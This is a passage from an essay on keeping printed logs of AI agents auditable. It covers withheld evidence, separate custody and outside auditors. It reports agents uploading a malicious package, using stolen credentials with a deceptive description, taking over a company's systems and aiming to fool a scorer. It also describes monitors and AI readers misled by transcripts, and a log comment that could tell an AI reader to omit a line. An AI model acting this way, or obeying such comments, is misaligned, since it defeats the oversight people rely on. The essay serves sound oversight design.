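P004417  14:02:09  proxy  asked:  rm -r /srv/backups/march  # approved, duplicates only
```

The server ignores everything after the `#`, so the comment does not affect the deletion, but it could persuade a reader that somebody had approved the deletion. The comment could also contain an instruction to leave the line out of the report, which an AI reader might follow. Printing does not remove this risk, because the text is the same once someone scans it.

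A transcript can mislead an AI reader even if the agent is not trying to. Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run had finished, would have caught its models' attacks. They caught every incident except one, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and this convinced the monitor that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 had tried to conceal anything.

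METR saw something similar at OpenAI. One logged agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and given it an innocent description. The AI model that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second AI model review the episode, and it responded that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol often took on the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about.

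METR also could not rule out that its AI readers had lied, although it found no case of this. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and the same model had taken part in that attack. A site can reduce this risk by using AI readers from two different companies.

The reader could also judge the actions before it sees the agent's explanations. In the March case, one model would read only the kernel line showing that `rm` had deleted a directory of backups, and a second would read the full text. If only the first model raised an alarm, a person should check whether the agent's explanation was true. Leaving out the explanations would lose useful evidence, because METR learned from the agents' reasoning that they wanted to fool an automated scorer. A person should also read some of the entries that neither model flagged, to look for anything both missed.

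### What an operator can withhold

The company that runs the agent usually owns the printer and the cabinet. If a customer asks for the March log, the company could leave out sheet 212, but the sheet numbers would show a gap. A dishonest company would be safer withholding a whole box and claiming that the printer was broken that month. It could also hand over genuine pages from a period when nothing went wrong.

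There are no known cases involving printed agent logs, but AI companies' safety reports show how much the selection of evidence can change a reader's view. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models and gave METR a fuller version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples found only in the fuller version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version could have checked every example in it and still overrated the monitoring.

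The same report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

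Companies can have good reasons to withhold evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and disclose that the missing evidence had mattered, so outsiders knew evidence was missing even though they could not check it. A company releasing a printed log that contains customers' names should give at least as much information by listing the number of each blacked-out line and the reason for removing it.

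A company can also influence an investigation by choosing its dates. OpenAI limited METR's work to June 26 through July 13, which left out the warnings in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. It also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report had included more than a hundred. OpenAI covered the earlier and later events in its own report, but METR did not have the chance to confirm that account.

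### Separate custody, two-person access and outside auditors

A site can make pages harder to withhold by giving a copy every evening to an outside keeper, such as a law firm, an insurer or a customer. With two-part paper, one copy can stay on site for daily reading while the other goes to the keeper in a sealed envelope. The keeper does not have to read it. The site should also send the keeper the last line number of the day, even when the agent has been idle. If the company later claims that the printer was broken in March, the keeper can disprove it with that month's envelopes and line numbers.

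However, the keeper may lose an envelope, or may agree to return one because it depends on the company for business. The envelopes also contain any secrets in the log. A company that cannot share them could send only the printed fingerprints, but then the keeper could not supply any missing text.

The originals kept on site can go in a cabinet with two locks, so that opening it requires two people. The keyholders should work in different departments, and neither should run the agent. This protects the pages from one careless or dishonest employee, but not from a manager who can give orders to both keyholders. The cabinet should not hold the only readable copy, because someone investigating an alarm at night should not have to wait for a second key.

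An outside auditor's request for records may reveal that some are missing, which locks cannot do. Anthropic found its overlooked transcripts while preparing files for METR. At OpenAI, METR first worked from about 285 selected transcripts and pointed out that they were incomplete. OpenAI then gave METR 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. An auditor checking a printed log should choose the dates and draw the sample rather than accept pages the company has prepared.

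Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot properly check Anthropic because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. It also wrote that, while drafting its report on OpenAI, it knew the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this had affected some of its judgement calls but that it stood by its conclusions.

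METR has nevertheless published conclusions that Anthropic probably did not welcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. The agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's four incidents gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff, but it runs for eight weeks and continues only if both sides agree.

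If an auditor already held the second copy of a printed log, the company could not take those pages back by ending the agreement. The auditor would still need the company's staff to explain many of the lines, much as METR needed three visits to find out who PHASEONE was.
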